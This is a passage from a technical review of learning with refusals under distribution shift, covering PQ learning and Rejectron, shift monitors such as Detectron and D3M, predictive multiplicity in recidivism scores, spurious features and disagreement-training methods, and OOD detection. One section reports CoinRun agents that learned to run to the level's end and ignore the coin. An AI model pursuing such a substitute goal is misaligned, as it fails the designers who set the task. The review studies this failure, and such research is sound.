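Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of learning *PQ learning*. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the new ones, which can be anything at all. The rule that assigns correct labels must stay the same. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

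Pr[x ∉ S] for x from P + Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) is wrong] for x from Q ≤ ε.

The first term is the share of familiar inputs that the learner refuses, and the second is the share of new inputs that it answers wrongly.

The definition doesn't limit refusals of new inputs, because Q might consist entirely of inputs whose labels the data leave open. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit that depends on how far the inputs have shifted:

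refusals under Q ≤ refusals under P + TV(P, Q).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a hospital starts taking 10% of its scans on a new machine, the distance is at most 10%, so a learner that refuses 1% of familiar scans refuses at most 11% of the new mix. This bound can be a large overestimate, because it assumes the learner might refuse every scan from the new machine, including any on which the hypotheses agree.

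A second limit covers inputs that have become more common. Refusing inputs that are at most five times as common under Q as under P can add at most five times the refusal rate under P to the refusal rate under Q. Under both limits, the refusals can still fall on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues say that PQ learning should not be used to classify gender from photographs when the training faces are mostly light-skinned, because refusing dark-skinned faces more often would itself be harmful. They recommend collecting more varied data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

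### Searching for a rival hypothesis

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled training data.
2. Search for a rival hypothesis c that agrees with h on the training inputs but differs from it on as many as possible of the new inputs that the learner hasn't yet refused.
3. If the best rival differs on at most a share ε of the new inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which h and c differ, and return to step 2.

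An ordinary training program can do the search by fitting a data set that contains n + 1 copies of every training example and one copy of each remaining new input with h's label reversed. Because of the copies, a single disagreement on the training data adds more errors than the rival could avoid by differing from h on every new input.

Few errors remain when the search stops. The correct hypothesis, which nobody has to identify, is itself a possible rival because it agrees with h on all the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the correct hypothesis would differ from h on all of those, and the search could not have stopped.

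In the interval example, 3 and 7 are positive, 10 is negative and the fitted interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5. Suppose ε is 5% and the learner receives 100 new inputs: 60 at 50, 38 at 5 and 2 at 8. The interval from 3 to 7 is a rival that gives a different answer at 8, but only 2% of the inputs are there, which is below ε, so the learner stops and answers all 100. If 30 of the 100 inputs were at 8, it would refuse all 30. In both cases it answers "no" for 50, because every rival also answers "no" there. The familiarity rule accepts 8 and refuses 50 however many inputs fall on each.

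### How many examples the search needs

The number of examples depends on how flexible the hypotheses are. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals, because they can label any two numbers in all four ways, but no interval includes the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. It is 3 for straight lines on a plane.

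Ignoring logarithmic factors, Rejectron can keep both errors and refusals down to about √(d/n). The square root comes from a trade-off:

- Each round refuses more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.
- Each rival agrees with h on all n training inputs, so it probably differs from h on no more than about d/n of familiar inputs.
- The rounds together therefore refuse at most about d/(nε) of familiar inputs.

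A smaller ε means fewer errors but more refusals, and the two limits are equal when ε = √(d/n).

The exact theorem limits refusals under P to ε* and errors under Q to 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

For straight lines on a plane, with a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, the limits are 1.9% for refusals and 3.7% for errors. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 16% and 32%, too loose to be of much practical use. But the limits also hold for the two arcs, where a learner that requires strict unanimity answers almost nothing.

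When P and Q are the same, an ordinary learner's error shrinks like d/n, so halving it takes twice as many examples, whereas halving √(d/n) takes four times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general. For every d, there are hypotheses and a pair of distributions for which no learner can reduce the sum of refusals and errors below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

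A similar guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm replaces any number of the new inputs. For example, if a spam filter decides in advance which messages to refuse, a spammer who finds one message it misclassifies can send that message thousands of times. Rejectron prevents this because, when h is wrong on a large group of inputs, some rival disagrees with h on them.

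The drawback is that the learner has to wait for a batch. In KWIK learning, where inputs arrive one at a time, no learner can handle intervals with a fixed number of "I don't know" replies. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late refusal is often still useful. A system could review its answers once a day, and a group of odd lung scans could reveal a new disease even if each scan looked normal when it arrived.

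### The same search without labels

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version called URejectron, which looks for any two hypotheses that agree on the training inputs but differ on many of the new ones, and refuses the inputs on which they differ. It ignores the training labels, so the two hypotheses can be ones that the data have already ruled out.

If enough of the new inputs are at 50, URejectron refuses them, because the intervals from 49 to 51 and from 60 to 61 both give "no" for 3, 7 and 10 but differ at 50. Rejectron answers there, because both intervals contradict the positive labels of 3 and 7, so it can't use either as a rival. With only three training inputs, URejectron would also refuse a large group at 5, where the intervals from 4 to 6 and from 60 to 61 differ.

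URejectron is in effect a familiarity test. It refuses a group of new inputs if two hypotheses can separate the group from everything in the training set. It differs from Rejectron mainly in ignoring the training labels, so comparing the two is a good way to examine the claim that a learner can safely accept unfamiliar inputs when the hypotheses agree. In Goldwasser and colleagues' illustration with straight-line boundaries, both algorithms refuse inputs very far from the training data whose labels are unpredictable, and both refuse a suspiciously dense cluster close to negative examples. Only URejectron refuses a third group, on which the lines that fit the training labels agree.

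The guarantees hardly reflect this advantage, because URejectron's limits on errors and on refusals of familiar inputs are almost the same as Rejectron's. Rejectron's only gain is that it answers more new inputs, and the theorems don't quantify how many more. URejectron works with any separately trained classifier and any number of categories, but it needs a training program that can fit the differences between pairs of hypotheses, which is a harder task.

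### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and then made two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel changed imperceptibly.

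The experiments used only the simplest form of URejectron, with one round. A second classifier was trained to tell the training images from the test images, and the system refused any image that this classifier marked as clearly belonging to the test set. With a suitable threshold, the system refused few familiar letters and made few errors on the images it answered, on both test sets. Without refusals, the two classifiers that identified letters had error rates of 1.3% and 3.6% on familiar letters.

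For comparison, the paper also tests SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the training data alone when to refuse. It refused 21% of familiar letters, 46% of the set with capitals and 24% of the set with copies. Its error rate was 0.02% on familiar letters and 0.81% on the set with capitals, so it handled a natural change well without seeing any test images in advance. The reported error rate for the set with copies was 76.78%, which seems to describe the altered copies alone, because half the set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost always got right.

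These results support looking at the new inputs before choosing which ones to refuse. They don't test whether agreement makes unfamiliar inputs safe, because the version Goldwasser and colleagues ran doesn't use the labels. It would refuse a capital letter it could identify as coming from the test set, even if every good hypothesis classified that letter correctly.

### Faster algorithms and small shifts

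Rejectron needs a training program that always finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors, and for many sets of hypotheses nobody knows a fast one. In 2021, Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that PQ learning without assumptions about the training distribution is as hard as another learning problem. Researchers believe that problem takes time exponential in the square root of the number of measurements, even for linear boundaries.

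*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids this by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, while the new inputs can be anything. For linear boundaries without label noise, the algorithm's running time is the number of measurements raised to a power that grows like log(1/ε). With label noise, the power grows like 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 for an ε of 10%, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory.

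Their main method removes outliers. It searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than under the training distribution, and refuses inputs where the square is very large. Suppose each input is a single number x, and the training distribution is a standard bell curve, so the average of x² is 1. If the average is 50 on the new inputs, some of them must be far from zero, and the algorithm refuses those beyond a certain distance. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains.

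This procedure doesn't use labels, so it also resembles a familiarity test more than a search for rival hypotheses. The hypotheses affect only how complicated the polynomials have to be. Goel and colleagues made the guarantee computable for several standard sets of hypotheses, but partly by giving up the feature that lets Rejectron answer for 50.

They also improved a related method that accepts or refuses each batch of new inputs as a whole. Earlier versions compared averages, such as the average of x², and could refuse a batch because of a shift much smaller than the target error rate. The new version accepts a batch if its total variation distance from the training distribution is at most about ε.

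Noise also limits what any algorithm can achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the best hypothesis is wrong on up to a fraction η of both the familiar and the new inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on new inputs and its refusal rate on familiar ones are both below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this bound is 5%.

### Raising an alarm about a whole batch

A hospital may need to know whether its classifier still works more than which scans to refuse. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) builds on Rejectron to test this without labels for the new inputs. Its method, *Detectron*, trains new classifiers to answer correctly on the training data but disagree with the deployed classifier on a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if they succeed much more often than on an equally large batch of familiar inputs.

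Ginsberg and colleagues made three changes to make the search work with real models. They replaced Rejectron's thousands of copies with a small weight on each new input, so small that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one correct training answer. They extended the search to more than two categories. To set the alarm, they ran the search on 100 batches of familiar inputs and chose a threshold that only 5% of the batches exceeded.

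They tested three shifts that they knew to be harmful:

- **Photographs**: a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 87% to 77% accuracy on a newer collection made to resemble it.
- **Tissue slides**: a cancer detector trained on slides from three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% at another hospital.
- **Heart disease**: a model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary was much worse at ranking patients in Switzerland and Long Beach.

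The table shows the percentage of shifted batches that each monitor flagged, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. The first three monitors compare only input distributions. The ordinary ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting points and are not trained to disagree.

| Monitor | Photographs (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
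| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 3 / 4 | 11 / 59 | 15 / 98 |
| Deep kernel test | 24 / 5 | 42 / 69 | 9 / 27 |
| H-divergence | 2 / 4 | 3 / 23 | 15 / 37 |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 23 / 74 | 10 / 13 | 2 / 32 |
| Detectron | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 | 24 / 82 |

Detectron did best in five of the six columns. The exception was heart disease with 50 patients, where a simple comparison of inputs flagged 98% of batches. A variant of Detectron that scores how uncertain the new classifiers are as a group, instead of counting disagreements, flagged all of them. On the photographs, Ginsberg and colleagues also found that as they added classifiers, the original classifier's accuracy rose on the images where every new classifier still agreed with it. The images removed by early disagreements therefore tended to be ones the original classifier got wrong, which supports the idea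 that agreement is a sign of safety.

All three shifts were harmful, however, so a monitor that flagged every change would have scored perfectly. The main reason to prefer a disagreement monitor is that it should ignore harmless changes. In an example from Ginsberg and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits rotated to five angles between 0 and 80 degrees did almost equally well at −5 and 85 degrees. An input monitor might flag the new angles even though the network's performance has barely changed.

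### Staying quiet when a shift is harmless

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor called D3M on a harmless shift. Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need retraining for every batch. The classifier's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. D3M draws 5,000 sets of answers from these ranges and records the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this share is higher than in nearly all of 1,000 familiar batches. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, which matters if those data are private medical records.

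The harmless shift came from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, which were used to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 performed about as well on later half-years up to 2021, and D3M had a low false-alarm rate there compared with the other monitors. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, whose death rate was about ten times as high. Performance dropped as they added more, and all the monitors detected it. This is encouraging evidence that disagreement can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, though it comes from a single set of records.

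D3M was less reliable on the benchmarks that Ginsberg and colleagues used. With batches of 50, it flagged 74% of the photograph batches, 99% of the tissue batches and 69% of the heart-disease batches. The heart-disease result had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With batches of 200, it flagged at least 99% of each kind. The comparison with Detectron also gives D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for the other monitors match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%.

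A classifier's answers may be right even where the data don't determine them, so disagreement doesn't prove that it is failing. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement and failure occur together if disagreement is higher on the new inputs than on familiar ones by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs. That difference can't exceed 100%, so the proof can't cover shifts with a distance of more than 50%, and an alarm on very unfamiliar inputs is only a reason to investigate.

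### When every hypothesis makes the same mistake

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the hypotheses could have disagreed about it. Suppose five networks each classify a new kind of picture correctly 80% of the time, choosing between two equally common labels, and all five give the same answer. If their mistakes are independent, the answer is right with probability

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 99.9%.

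If the hypotheses all make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the probability is still 80%. For example, five networks that sort tanks by brightness would all be wrong about an American tank in sunshine.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes an experiment in which a classifier learns to tell even digits from odd ones using only the digits 0 to 5, then classifies 0 to 9. Networks that fit the training digits seem likely to share mistakes on the new ones. For example, a handwritten 9 can look much like a 4, so many networks might agree that it is even.

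Defenders of ambiguity-based deferral can reply that the learner should search for a dissenting hypothesis instead of waiting for one to turn up. A designer could train a sixth network to classify all the training pictures correctly but give the opposite answer for the sunny American tank. A network that sorts by the shape of the tank can do this, so the data did not force the first five networks to agree. The tissue-slide results suggest that such a search can help a lot. With 50 slides, disagreement in an ordinary ensemble revealed the shift in 13% of batches, while Detectron revealed it in 96%.

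A search can find only the hypotheses that the learner considers, though. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a curved boundary and two groups of new points, one near the training data and one farther away. If the learner considers only straight lines, all the lines that fit the training data agree about both groups, even though the true boundary is curved. Simple curves that fit the data disagree only about the distant group, and more complicated curves disagree about both. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that models that are too simple usually also do badly on familiar test data, so designers would probably notice. But this check can fail when the familiar inputs don't include the region where the simple model is wrong, as with the single interval that is perfect between 1 and 12 but wrong about 50.

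Very flexible models have the opposite problem. Ginsberg and colleagues found that large networks, if trained for long enough, learn to disagree about every input in a batch, familiar or not. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early, and suggest doing so when about half of a familiar batch is in dispute. This works for comparing batches, but the amount of disagreement then depends on how long training runs. A single unfamiliar input may remain undisputed only because training stopped too soon.

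D3M has a related weakness. If the hypotheses that fit the training data can disagree at least as much about familiar inputs as about new ones, their disagreement on a new batch does not stand out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that even an idealised version of D3M then detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many inputs it is given. A more accurate classifier makes this problem less likely, because fewer other hypotheses match its accuracy.

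Finding a mistake that every hypothesis shares requires labels. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen unfamiliar inputs on which the hypotheses agree, and every answer is right, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one mistake about 95% of the time. But labels for new inputs are not always available. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a messaging platform that can train its classifier on public messages but must also classify private ones, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label.

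## Familiar-looking inputs on which hypotheses disagree

A familiarity test accepts disputed inputs such as 8.5 in the interval example, because nothing about them is unusual. Such inputs arise when equally accurate models give different answers about ordinary cases, and when two features that always occurred together in the training data appear separately.

### Equally accurate models with different answers

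Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term *predictive multiplicity* for problems where models with almost the same accuracy give conflicting predictions. They take the most accurate classifier in a set of hypotheses as a baseline. Its competitors are all the classifiers in the set whose error rate on the training data is at most ε higher, so together they form a version space for noisy data. Two measures describe how much they conflict:

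- *Ambiguity* is the share of training examples on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that would change if the designer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

One of their examples could describe 100 patients and two drugs. 25 patients took neither drug, 25 took both, 25 took only the first, and 25 took only the second. Those who took exactly one drug recovered, and the rest stayed ill. A linear classifier can classify at most three of these four groups correctly, so there are four equally good classifiers, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them differ on 50 patients, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever one is the baseline, at least one of the other three differs from it on each patient, so the ambiguity is 100%.

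Both measures count training examples. A nearest-neighbour test would accept every disputed case, because a training example is at distance zero from the training data.

The discrepancy has a simple upper limit. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error) + ε.

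With an ε of 1%, the limit is 67% for a baseline error of 33% and 5% for a baseline error of 2%. Ambiguity has no such limit, because different competitors can differ from the baseline on different people. If the learner considers every possible function, changing the baseline's answer for any one of 1,000 training examples adds at most 0.1 percentage points of error, so with an ε of 1% every example is ambiguous, however accurate the baseline is.

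Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight US datasets used to predict whether people will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. They considered only linear classifiers and set ε to 1%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On one dataset, drawn from records of the COMPAS risk score, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. On a related dataset about violent crime, competing classifiers gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. A system that deferred on every conflict would send about twice the share of African-Americans to a human reviewer as of white people.

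Marx and colleagues trained a new classifier for each person and forced it to contradict the baseline about that person, much as El-Yaniv and Wiener did to compute their disbelief index. They also tried a less thorough search, training 1,100 classifiers on the COMPAS data and varying only the training settings. This search missed most of the conflicts, giving an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

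### Newer measurements

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a more recent study, found less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models that were almost equally accurate on past releases, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models weighted the risk factors quite differently but tended to make the same mistakes.

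Singh and Castillo required that an adverse factor never lower a person's score and that error rates be similar across groups. They suggest that these extra requirements may have reduced the conflict. However, their 78 models came from a search for fair models, and the COMPAS comparison suggests that a search for models that disagree would have found more conflict.

They also propose an alternative to deferral, giving each person the lowest risk score that any model assigns, because they argue that doubt should count in the prisoner's favour. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this policy cut the false alarm rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

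*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance also gave different predictions for individual patients. Higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate, as the limit on discrepancy would suggest. The amount of conflict depends on which models count as equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that it changed considerably when the researchers selected competing models by a different performance measure. A designer who wants a system to defer when models disagree therefore has to choose a performance measure and decide how close two models' scores must be to count as equally good.

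A familiarity test can be combined with a confidence threshold, which would catch many of these cases. In the Catalan data, the models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off, and some of the uncertainty about them comes from noise that no choice of model can remove. A threshold helps with ordinary borderline cases like these, but not when a classifier is confident because it relies on the wrong feature.

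### Features that come apart

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 500 | 0 |
| **Camel** | 0 | 500 |

Sorting by animal and sorting by background both classify all 1,000 pictures correctly, but they give a cow on sand opposite labels. The tank parable has the same structure.

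A test that scores each feature separately would not detect that cows on sand are missing from the pictures, though counting the combinations would. Half the pictures show a cow and half show sand, so the test would assign cows on sand a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, the same as cows on grass.

Image detectors usually compare pixels or the internal features of a trained network, rather than a list of features such as "cow" and "sand". Either comparison can miss a new combination of the two.

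One feature can dominate a score based on pixels. Suppose the background fills 90% of each picture. Because dunes and shadows vary, a new picture of a camel on sand differs from the nearest training picture in 5% to 30% of its pixels. Replacing the camel with a cow changes at most another 10%, so most pictures of cows on sand stay within the normal range.

A network's internal features may omit the animal altogether, because a network can sort pictures by background without recording which animal is present. If its features record only "sand", a cow on sand has the same features as 500 training pictures, so its distance from them is zero.

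Both problems may have occurred in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program steers a character to a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. On new levels with the coin elsewhere, the agents often missed it and skilfully carried on to the right-hand end.

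In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent request help from a second agent that had trained on the new levels. They used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to request help. Some rules measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move. Others applied a novelty detector to the game image or to the agent's internal features. At the same rate of requests, the novelty detectors did about as well as requesting help at random moments, and the uncertainty rules did worse. Under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly requested help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

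Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels for the image detector to register that it has moved. To examine the agent's internal features, they trained two controllers directly on the new levels to learn when help was useful. The controller that saw the game image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to do so near ledges. The agent's features therefore appear to lack information about the coin that the image contains.

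Novelty and uncertainty tests failed in these experiments, but the experiments don't show that a disagreement test would have done better, because the agent had only one hypothesis about its goal. *CoinRun* (2023) proposes an agent that plays the same game but learns several hypotheses about what earns the reward.

### Searching for the second hypothesis

Ordinary ensembles often don't show the disagreement because their members learn the same shortcut. Two methods from early 2022 instead train for disagreement.

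Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their method D-BAT. They train a first network as usual, then train a second one to minimise

(error on the training data) + α × (agreement with the first network on unlabelled inputs).

The weight α sets how much the disagreement matters. For a single unlabelled picture, the agreement is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "cow". The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. If both assign 90% to "cow", the penalty is 1.7. If the second assigns 10% instead, the penalty falls to 0.2.

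If the first network sorts by background and the unlabelled pictures show cows on sand and camels on grass, the second has to sort by animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result like this for two binary features that always match in training. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the features don't match.

The D-BAT experiments used artificial tasks with a perfect shortcut and more natural datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on test data. The D-BAT figures are for the better of its two networks, chosen using validation data.

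| Task | Ordinary network | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with its own colour in training | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Coats and dresses, each beside a matching digit | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Cars and trucks, each beside a matching digit | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Land and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 |
| Household and office objects in a new style of picture | 50.4 | 51.1 |

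In these tests, the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in those inputs with other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on the third task was only 58%.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. They point out that a network can disagree without using a new feature, simply by reversing the first network's answers on the unlabelled inputs. Their two classifiers share most of one network, and the training penalises the *mutual information* between their answers. This quantity is zero when one answer gives no clue to the other. The full objective is

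(training error of both) + λ₁ × (mutual information on unlabelled inputs) + λ₂ × (imbalance of labels).

The last term discourages a classifier from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. Afterwards, the system requests labels for the inputs on which the two classifiers differ most, and keeps the classifier that gets more of them right. In the cow example, the label of one cow on sand would be enough to choose between them.

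The hardest bird test of DivDis used training pictures in which every water bird had a water background and every land bird a land background. The score was accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4% and an ordinary ensemble 34.8%. Letting the ensemble use requested labels to choose its best member raised its score only to 36.0%, so the gain came mainly from training the classifiers to differ.

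These results show that a second hypothesis consistent with the data often exists and that a search can find it. They are weaker evidence for deferral, because both teams used disagreement mainly to get a better classifier, not to decide which inputs to refuse.

### What later work found

The search for hypotheses that disagree depends heavily on the unlabelled inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, explain that D-BAT trains hypotheses to disagree on every unlabelled input, so it works best when the features never match there. DivDis trains them to disagree on about half, so it works best when matches and mismatches are equally common. They found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix was wrong for the method. If the features always match in the unlabelled data too, neither method can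 separate them. Choosing the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve it.

Training methods for agents have a similar limitation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that designers can train on levels where the true goal and the substitute goal require different behavior. According to the paper, other assumptions may be necessary if no such level is available before deployment.

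The 2022 methods also produced little disagreement on a large, varied collection. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of five networks on the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures. On slightly corrupted pictures, an ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.09 different answers per picture, while ensembles trained with D-BAT or DivDis gave 1.04. Rubinstein and colleagues' own method encourages disagreement on training pictures that are difficult for the ensemble, so it needs no unlabelled collection. One version gave 5.00 different answers per picture, the maximum possible, on both corrupted and ordinary pictures, so a system that deferred whenever those networks disagreed would have answered almost nothing. Rubinstein and colleagues instead use a graded score, which was slightly higher for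 the corrupted pictures (4.16) than for ordinary ones (3.98).

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this approach using satellite and aerial images. It describes a network with several outputs, trained with a random 30% of its images blurred. The training rewards correct answers from every output on clear images and disagreement on blurred ones. This avoids a separate collection of images, but it may not help with features that always occur together, because blurring a cow on grass doesn't produce a cow on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which a network learns to disagree on the unlabelled inputs without learning a second feature because it can easily tell them from the training data.

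### Whether a better description would reveal the new combination

Defenders of novelty-based abstention can blame the description of the inputs instead of the rule. A detector that records both the animal and the background can flag an unusual pairing. Suppose the 1,000 training pictures show 490 cows on grass, 490 camels on sand, ten cows on sand and ten camels on grass. If the detector codes each feature as +1 or −1, the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean is 1.0 for a cow on grass and 7.1 for a cow on sand.

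Some evidence supports this reply. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to tell water birds from land birds, then showed them landscapes without birds. A detector based on the networks' output scores, set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, also accepted 60% of these landscapes when background and bird were unrelated in training. It accepted 74% when background and bird matched in 90% of the training pictures. Detectors that used the networks' internal features generally did better, but they still accepted most of the landscapes when the level of matching was intermediate.

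Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got much better results with a network trained on a large general collection and not trained further on the birds. Nearest-neighbour distance in its features detected the empty landscapes with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.623 for confidence. Further training on the bird pictures generally made detection worse, which fits the idea that a network drops information its task doesn't require. General features are not always enough, though. In a test on photographs of faces, where the categories were hair colours and the unfamiliar inputs were bald men, the best method reached an AUROC of only 0.616.

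These tests use a familiar setting without a familiar object. A cow on sand is harder to flag because both the cow and the sand are familiar. Zohrabi and colleagues' method tries to give rare pairings within a category their own reference points so that the detector will accept them. This is sensible if the classifier sorts by animal but dangerous if it sorts by background. The results support the claim that a better description preserves the necessary information, but they don't show that a familiarity test will use that information to reject the right pictures.

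A more detailed description also makes more combinations new. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million possible combinations, and 10,000 training pictures can include fewer than 1% of them. If the features vary fairly independently, a test that refused every new combination would refuse nearly all ordinary pictures, so the designer has to decide which combinations matter. Disagreement among hypotheses gives a basis for that decision. If both cows and camels sometimes wear collars in the training pictures, the data rule out sorting by collar, and hypotheses need not disagree about a cow with a new combination of collar and ear tag. They disagree about a cow on sand because animal and background always go together in the training pictures. But if the learner also considers special rules for every combination of features, it has to defer on nearly all new pictures, just as the test would.

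## Inputs from classes the learner has never seen

When hypotheses disagree about a cow on sand, one of them is right, and a person can say which. But if a classifier has only the labels "cat" and "dog", every hypothesis is wrong about an aeroplane, because each must give it one of those two labels. Realizability fails because neither label fits, wherever the learner draws the boundary between them. Researchers call the arrival of inputs from unseen classes *semantic shift*, and it gives critics their strongest case against ambiguity-based deferral.

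Suppose a learner sorts animals into cats and dogs by weight. The cats in its training data weigh 3 to 5 kg and the dogs weigh 10 to 40 kg. Each hypothesis is a cut-off weight, with cats below it and dogs above. The data place the cut-off somewhere between 5 and 10 kg, so the learner asks about a 7 kg dachshund. But it answers "dog" for a 40,000 kg aeroplane, because every remaining cut-off gives that answer.

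More hypotheses might help by accident. If some of them allowed for very heavy cats, the learner would ask about the aeroplane, but it would ask whether the aeroplane was a cat or a dog. It might also start asking about large mastiffs.

A familiarity rule that accepts any weight within 2 kg of a training example rejects the aeroplane but accepts a 4 kg rabbit. Ambiguity-based deferral also accepts the rabbit, so the learner answers "cat" under either rule. Neither rule can detect an unseen class that matches a known one on everything the learner measures.

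### Confident answers about unseen classes

Li and colleagues (2025) criticize out-of-distribution (OOD) detection based on confidence scores or on distances between a network's internal features, because both measures can look normal for an input from an unseen class.

They tested confidence on 14 image classifiers, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the familiar data. They measured *FPR@95*, the share of unfamiliar pictures that a test accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A test that refused 5% of inputs at random would score 95%. Averaged over the classifiers and three unfamiliar collections, a threshold on the largest category score accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures. Thresholds on three other scores computed from the same outputs also each accepted over 60% on average. For pictures from ImageNet categories outside the familiar 1,000, the threshold on the largest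 category score accepted 83% with a small network and 56% with a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data.

In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from real trucks.

A network can also have low confidence on familiar pictures. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all ImageNet categories, so the network divides its score among them. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that had several valid labels with pictures of unseen categories, confidence separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A system that treated low confidence as a sign of novelty would therefore misclassify many of these familiar photographs as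 new.

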